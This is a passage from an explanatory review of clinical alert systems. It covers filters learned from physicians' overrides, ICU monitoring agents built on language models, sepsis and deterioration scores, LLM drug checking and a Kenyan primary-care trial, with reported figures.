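| Valid, overridden | 90 | Hides | Shows |
| Irrelevant, overridden | 810 | Hides | Hides |

The filter trained on physicians' responses would hide 90 of the 190 valid alerts, or 47%. It would still be perfect when judged by those responses, because it would hide no alert that physicians followed.

Physicians were already overriding those 90 alerts, so hiding them would do little harm at first, but the hospital would lose the chance of a better response. If physicians saw only the 190 valid alerts and paid enough attention to follow 70% of them, they would act on 133. With the 90 alerts hidden, they could act on at most 100.

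The invented numbers are plausible. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a review of medical records, found that only 7.3% of alerts were appropriate and that 6% led to an inappropriate response. At the hospital where nearly every override of a kidney alert was a mistake, a filter trained on responses could have hidden most kidney alerts.

Retraining doesn't solve the problem, because clinicians can't respond to hidden alerts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure responses to the reminders they hid. If a filter hides a valid alert because physicians were overworked one winter, later records will contain no new responses to that alert that could be used to correct the filter.

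*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem called suppression bias. In its example, a system advises 50 primary care clinicians to start patients on a certain heart-failure drug. If 35 decline because they have never done so, a simple model will classify the advice as bad and stop giving it, even though the advice is correct and the clinicians need help to follow it.

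### Ways to protect valid warnings

The most direct remedy is to train the filter on whether an alert was right. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at a Korean university hospital that learned from about 139,000 children's prescriptions, including 1,609 known errors. Combined with the existing rules, it reduced alerts from 1,613 a month to 158. About 73% of its alerts were correct, but it missed roughly one error in five. Such labels also take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to decide which prescriptions were wrong.

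For some alerts, the patient's record contains better evidence of whether to hide them than physicians' responses do. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, warns that a filter based on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. It instead uses records showing that a patient tolerates the drug, which is a good reason to hide an allergy alert regardless of how physicians have responded to it.

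Singh and colleagues would keep learning from overrides but give them different weights. In simplified form, their model is

P(override) = σ(β × [value of the clinician's choice − value of the advice]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ.

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and κ is the clinician's skill with the treatment, from 0 to 1. When β is small, the clinician's response is close to a coin toss and is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Suppose β is 0.3 for the 35 inexperienced clinicians and 3 for the 15 who accept the advice. If the model starts neutral, the responses count as 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 against the advice and 15 × 3 = 45 in favour, so the system keeps giving it.

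κ is hard to measure because the record doesn't show whether a clinician declined out of inexperience or good judgement. Singh and colleagues propose estimating it from override patterns and patients' outcomes. They work for Altitude, a company that has used the approach in chronic disease care, and have not yet published a test of its predictions.

A simpler precaution is to exempt alerts about the most dangerous errors from filtering. No filter should hide a warning about a 39-fold overdose, however often physicians dismiss dose alerts. The hospital still has to decide which alerts to exempt, and the Dutch interviews suggest that its physicians will disagree about the choice.

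Having people approve each change also helps. At Vanderbilt, for example, reviewers rejected some of the model's suggestions. But reviewers' judgment is not fully independent of the overrides. Vanderbilt's committee met monthly to look at alerts with low acceptance rates, so it started from the same evidence as the model. Even when the committee and the model agreed, both could have been wrong about an alert that staff should have followed. Reviewers should therefore also see a sample of the patients each suggested exclusion would affect, including what happened to them after staff dismissed the alert.

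No published study appears to have measured whether patients were harmed because a learned filter hid an alert. Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies of AI for improving drug alerts, only two of which put a system into practice: the one in Korea and MedAware on Segal's ward. Nobody had tested any of the ten at an outside hospital. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, still say that only single-site studies have shown learned suppression to be feasible, although their main search ended in March 2024.

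A hospital could check whether its filter causes harm by still showing a random sample of the alerts the filter would hide. In the example above, showing 5% of the 900 hidden alerts would add 45 alerts, of which four or five would be valid. Reviewers could use this sample to estimate how many valid alerts the filter was hiding, and physicians' responses would give the model new data. With enough alerts, the hospital could also compare injuries between patients whose alerts it showed and those whose alerts it hid.

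## Rules, learned models and language-model agents compared on the same intensive-care records

A filter can only remove alerts that a rule has already produced. A language-model agent could instead review each patient every hour and raise its own alerts. Such an agent is a language model that can search a record and run calculators over several steps. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared one such agent, ICUGuardian, with guideline rules, threshold rules and trained models. Every method used the same patients' records, so the study is one of the few direct comparisons between types of alert.

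### Replaying 100 intensive-care stays

The team replayed 100 stays from three American databases in one-hour steps, totalling 317.5 patient-days and 7,742 hourly assessments. At each step, a method could use only what staff had recorded by then. The team also hid discharge diagnoses, typed notes and the end times of treatments still in progress, because these could reveal what happened next. In two of the databases, laboratory results appeared at the time staff took the sample, earlier than a physician would have seen them, but all the methods shared this advantage.

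The team counted how many of 442 reference events each method caught:

- 61 new treatments, which were drugs to raise blood pressure, mechanical ventilation, continuous dialysis and blood products
- 175 cases of multi-organ deterioration, based on standard criteria for organ failure, sepsis and kidney injury, in the 50 stays from one database
- 206 cases in which a single measurement became dangerous, such as blood oxygen below 88% or potassium above 6 mEq/L.

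An alert about a treatment counted if it came after the first evidence that the patient needed the treatment and before staff started it. An alert about deterioration had to come within two hours before or after the event and could match only one event.

The main measure of alert burden was

alerts per detected event = all alerts / events caught.

A method that raises 714 alerts and catches 122 events therefore scores 5.9. The score includes both false alarms and repeated alerts, since staff have to deal with both. But a method that is often wrong can get the same score as one that is right and repeats itself.

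### Predicting treatments

The rules came from nine published guidelines. The four predictive models were trained on 14,785 other stays to predict whether a treatment would start within six hours. Five language models also ran as single agents with access to the record, guideline advice and calculators.

| Method | Treatments caught, out of 61 | Alerts per treatment caught | Alerts per treatment caught, repeats grouped |
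|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline rules | 30 (49.2%) | 42.8 | 6.5 |
| LightGBM (trained model) | 26 (42.6%) | 72.1 | 10.6 |
| LSTM (trained model) | 26 (42.6%) | 128.3 | 11.6 |
| CNN (trained model) | 18 (29.5%) | 37.1 | 8.2 |
| Random forest (trained model) | 14 (23.0%) | 35.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 33 (54.1%) | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 38 (62.3%) | 85.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.5 alone | 25 (41.0%) | 35.0 | 9.9 |
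| ICUGuardian, using Qwen3.5 | 48 (78.7%) | 5.6 | 4.5 |

ICUGuardian caught the most treatments with the fewest alerts. It caught almost twice as many treatments as Qwen3.5 alone, with 69% fewer alerts. This is the fairest comparison because both used the same language model.

The last column counts a run of alerts about the same treatment as one. Counted this way, the guideline rules produced 6.5 alerts per treatment caught instead of 42.8, so most of their alert burden came from repetition. Yang and colleagues tested a version of the threshold rules with a pause after each alert, but evidently didn't do the same for the guideline rules. A pause might have brought the guideline rules close to ICUGuardian's alert burden, although they would still have missed half of the treatments.

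The guideline rules also did slightly better overall than any single agent or trained model, with an F1 score of 23.5%, compared with 22.2% for the best single agent and 17.2% for the best trained model. These gaps could be due to chance, but the newer methods were not clearly better than rules in this test. The trained models may have been at a disadvantage because the team trained them on one database and applied them to all three without refitting.

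Only seven of the 40 branches in the guideline rules produced alerts. Four concerned ventilation, two concerned red-cell transfusion and one concerned drugs to raise blood pressure. None of the branches for dialysis, platelets or plasma fired. Some of these branches may describe situations that did not occur in 100 stays. Others depend on facts missing from the structured data, such as respiratory distress or a planned procedure. The rules treated these facts as unknown, and an unknown fact could not trigger an alert.

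Missing information also limited ICUGuardian. It missed 13 treatments. In seven of those cases, it recorded the abnormality but did not find enough evidence that the patient needed the treatment. In one of the seven, it identified a clotting problem but raised no alert for plasma because the record showed no active bleeding. A physician might have described bleeding in a note, but the replay hid the notes from every method.

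### Detecting deterioration

For deterioration, the team used threshold rules that checked the standard criteria every hour. One version raised an alert every time a patient met a criterion. The other waited 12 hours before repeating the same alert.

| Method | Multi-organ events caught | Alerts per event | Single-measurement events caught | Alerts per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 84.6% | 45.3 | 71.8% | 18.3 |
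| Threshold rule with 12-hour pause | 69.7% | 5.9 | 70.9% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 19.4% | 5.7 | 85.0% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 22.3% | 10.5 | 85.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5 alone | 13.1% | 9.9 | 78.2% | 7.3 |
| ICUGuardian, using Qwen3.5 | 71.4% | 2.6 | 97.6% | 1.2 |

The pause removed almost 90% of the multi-organ alerts, but the rule then missed 26 events it had previously caught. ICUGuardian caught about as many multi-organ events as the rule with the pause (a difference of 1.7 percentage points, confidence interval −2.9 to 6.2), but raised 319 alerts instead of 714.

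The rule with the pause might have done better if the pause had been longer than 12 hours. Yang and colleagues chose the length by testing 2, 4, 6 and 12 hours on separate patients, and the F1 score rose with each increase, but they did not test anything longer.

The single agents missed most of the multi-organ events. They had calculators for the relevant scores, but these scores combine results for several organs and compare current results with earlier ones. Each hourly assessment started a new conversation, so an agent had information from earlier hours only if it retrieved notes it had saved or searched the record again. The rule with the pause had a higher F1 score than each of the single agents on both kinds of deterioration.

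The deterioration events are defined by fixed criteria, which also favours methods that apply such criteria. A threshold rule that checked every new reading, rather than only the latest one each hour, would presumably catch nearly all the single-measurement events. ICUGuardian applies the same criteria in its hourly update, so some of its success comes from built-in rules. The treatment results are a better test of judgement because they depend on physicians' decisions.

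### The patient history and the alert manager

ICUGuardian divides the work among several agents that share a stored patient history. At the start, one agent uses the guidelines to write a monitoring plan, which then stays fixed. Every hour, a second agent updates this history, including trends, current treatments and any criteria the patient meets. A third agent compares the history with the plan and proposes alerts.

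A fixed program, rather than a language model, then determines whether staff receive each alert. In outline:

- IF the alert recommends a treatment the patient is already receiving, THEN withhold it
- IF staff have already had an alert about this problem AND the problem is unresolved AND there is no new evidence of worsening, THEN withhold it
- OTHERWISE send it and record it in the history.

In one replayed case, the system raised an alert when a patient's mean blood pressure was 64. The pressure rose briefly to 67 and then fell to 60. The patient was no longer receiving norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The system sent a new alert recommending the drug 79 minutes before staff restarted it. A 12-hour pause on blood-pressure alerts after the first alert could have blocked the new one.

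The manager is therefore more selective than the quiet periods that hospitals use with sepsis scores. It can still withhold a useful alert if the history is wrong or the patient's worsening is not recorded, but only one of the 13 treatments was missed because the manager withheld a repeat alert.

The team removed one part of the system at a time and ran each version on the 50 stays from the first database:

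| Version | Multi-organ events caught | Multi-organ alerts | Single-measurement events caught | Single-measurement alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.4% | 319 | 94.8% | 76 |
| Written instructions instead of the fixed manager | 48.0% | 246 | 91.4% | 237 |
| No hourly update of the patient history | 23.4% | 206 | 51.7% | 184 |
| No monitoring plan | 27.4% | 258 | 41.4% | 242 |

When the team replaced the fixed manager with instructions telling the language model when to repeat an alert, single-measurement alerts tripled. Under the same instructions, multi-organ alerts fell, but so did the number of events caught, so the model was probably withholding alerts it should have sent. This is good evidence for leaving decisions about repeats to ordinary code. The effect of removing the plan is harder to interpret, because the team removed the fixed deterioration criteria along with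 it.

When the team replaced Qwen3.5 with GPT-5.5 inside ICUGuardian, the full system still did much better than GPT-5.5 alone. This test matters because stronger language models than those compared above were available by the time the paper appeared, and they might need less help with memory and repetition.

### What physicians thought of the timing

Three intensive-care physicians reviewed 46 alerts, each paired with the time staff started the treatment. They did not know which time came from the system. They rated how appropriate a warning would be at each time on a scale of 1 to 5, and found 82.6% of the alert times acceptable (a score of at least 3). The alerts came a median of 4.84 hours before treatment.

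The average score was 3.70 for the alert times and 3.49 for the actual start times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians preferred the alert time in 30% of assessments, preferred the start time in 20%, and accepted both in another 30%. Alerts more than 12 hours early averaged 2.73, but there were only five of them.

These ratings show that many of the early warnings were reasonable, but all 46 alerts concerned patients who eventually received the treatment. Of ICUGuardian's 271 treatment alerts, 195 matched no reference event, including 128 for treatments that the patient never received during the recorded stay. In 83 of those 128 cases, the patient had a relevant abnormality, such as low blood pressure, when the alert appeared. Some of these alerts may have been correct, but an abnormality alone doesn't show that the patient needed treatment. The physicians would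 have had to review them too to determine how many were false.

Physicians' actions are an imperfect standard. In a separate test, *RealICU* (2026) instead had senior physicians judge each half-hour of care after seeing the patient's whole course. Agents with structured memory reasoned better over long stays but still made unsafe recommendations.

### How far the replay can be trusted

Yang and colleagues designed both ICUGuardian and the test. They froze the 100 test stays before running any system and used different patients during development, which reduces the risk that they adjusted the system to fit the answers. But there were only 61 treatment events, so the estimated share of treatments caught is imprecise (confidence interval 69% to 88%).

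The alert burden would still be considerable. On the 50 stays from the first database, ICUGuardian raised 499 alerts across all three tasks, or about three per patient-day. At that rate, a 20-bed unit would get roughly 60 a day, in addition to its bedside alarms. The number in practice would probably be lower, because the team chose stays with a moderate number of events and many ordinary patients have fewer. Yang and colleagues caution that their alert counts can be used to compare methods but not to predict the burden in routine care.

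The study replayed intensive-care records, so no nurse or physician received an alert while caring for these patients. It therefore can't show how staff would respond to the alerts, and it did not measure overrides, alert fatigue or patient outcomes.

### Simple scores against commercial models

A larger comparison also found that learned alerts do not always outperform simple ones. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, applied six warning scores to 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Three were commercial products that the study classed as AI, and three were simple scores such as NEWS. The team set the thresholds to catch a similar share of deteriorations at individual readings, then counted the results for whole stays:

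| Score | Patients with an alert | Deteriorations caught, out of 16,693 | Positive predictive value, per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS (simple) | 115,301 | 14,055 | 9.5% |
| eCART (commercial) | 73,761 | 13,989 | 17.3% |
| Epic Deterioration Index (commercial) | 121,471 | 13,685 | 6.3% |
| Rothman Index (commercial) | 76,287 | 11,805 | 6.9% |

The Epic Deterioration Index, which the New Jersey hospitals use, produced alerts for more patients than NEWS and caught fewer deteriorations. eCART was much better. It missed 66 more deteriorations than NEWS but produced alerts for 41,540 fewer patients, or about 630 fewer for each additional miss.

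This result is not independent, because staff of AgileMD, which sells eCART, co-wrote the study. The comparison between NEWS and Epic's score is more convincing, since nobody sells NEWS. The practical lesson for a hospital is to test a commercial model against NEWS on its own patients before paying for it.

Adding fixed criteria to a good model may also improve it only slightly. *Hospital-Wide Sepsis Detection* describes BiAlert Sepsis, which combines a trained model with an older set of sepsis criteria. The combined system produced 40% fewer false alarms than the best fixed criteria, but most of the benefit came from the model. Adding the criteria raised specificity only from 83% to 84% and left sensitivity at 93%.

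### Reading notes only when the score is uncertain

A language model can do more for a learned score when it adds information that the score doesn't use. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, did this with COMPOSER, a learned sepsis score at the University of California San Diego. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the combined system works as follows:

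- IF the score is above 0.75, THEN raise an alert
- IF the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, THEN have a language model search the notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that can resemble it
- IF a fixed calculator ranks sepsis among the five likeliest conditions AND the notes suggest a bacterial infection, THEN raise an alert.

The calculator uses Bayes' rule. For each condition, it multiplies how common the condition is by how often each sign in the notes occurs with it:

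P(condition | signs) ∝ P(condition) × P(sign 1 | condition) × P(sign 2 | condition) × …

The language model only identifies which signs are present, and the calculator ranks the conditions. This version caught 72% of sepsis cases. When the team instead asked the language model directly whether each patient with an uncertain score had sepsis, the system caught 34%. The language model, Mixtral 8x7B, is now old, so a current one would probably do better at both tasks.

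The team ran the system in two emergency departments for six weeks in 2024, covering 754 visits:

| | Learned score alone | Score, notes and calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per day in a 20-bed unit | about 16 | about 4 |

The improvement is probably smaller than reported, because the team counted correct and false alerts differently. An alert was correct if sepsis ranked in the top five for a patient who had it, but false only if sepsis ranked first for a patient who did not. The live system would also have raised alerts when sepsis ranked second to fifth for patients without it, but the count appears to leave those out. The study also included only patients whose score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, so the sensitivity excludes patients with sepsis whose score never did.

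Staff could not see the alerts, so this test measured accuracy in a working hospital but not how staff would respond. Two physicians reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection. The alerts for those 31 patients might have been useful even though the patients did not have sepsis.

### Language models for checking drugs

Reading notes and reports can also help with drug orders. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared a new system with a rule-based checker. The checker found none of the real risks for special populations, such as frail patients or those with kidney disease, because the relevant facts were in notes and laboratory reports instead of coded fields. The new system found most of these risks, and its alerts were correct more often than the checker's in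 every category. But when it checked whether a drug suited the patient's diagnosis, only 46% of its alerts were correct, partly because it flagged uses that were routine in the hospital.

Replacing a rule-based drug-interaction checker with a general chatbot could make the alert burden worse. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* compared ChatGPT-5 with the interaction checker in UpToDate, a widely used medical reference, for intensive-care patients. ChatGPT-5 flagged significantly more interactions, and the two agreed only modestly. The study used UpToDate as the standard, so some of the additional warnings may have been correct. But physicians already override most interaction alerts, so a longer list is unlikely to help unless the new warnings are more relevant.

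Language models may be more useful for assisting pharmacists than for replacing them. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared pharmacists, a language model and the two together on 91 invented drug errors. The combination was the most accurate, at 61%. That still leaves many errors, and written cases can't show how well pharmacists would use the advice on a busy shift.

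### How staff responded in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on staff response comes from primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model that checked their notes and raised alerts. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

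A panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They acted at least partly on about three-quarters of the alerts, far more than hospital physicians usually do with drug-interaction alerts. However, the panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about how far to follow the advice unjustified. Since nearly all the advice was good, the officers probably should have followed more of it.

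Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Officers with the system wrote better notes and treatment plans, but as with the kidney alerts, the changes in care did not clearly improve patients' outcomes.

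The clinics' 2024 results also show why high average accuracy is not enough. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found that the system had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and that the recommendation was still in the final record in 67 of those. The system also fully removed a risk from the officer's original notes in 118 visits. A hospital that tests similar alerts should therefore count any new errors that staff accept, as well as the original errors that they correct.
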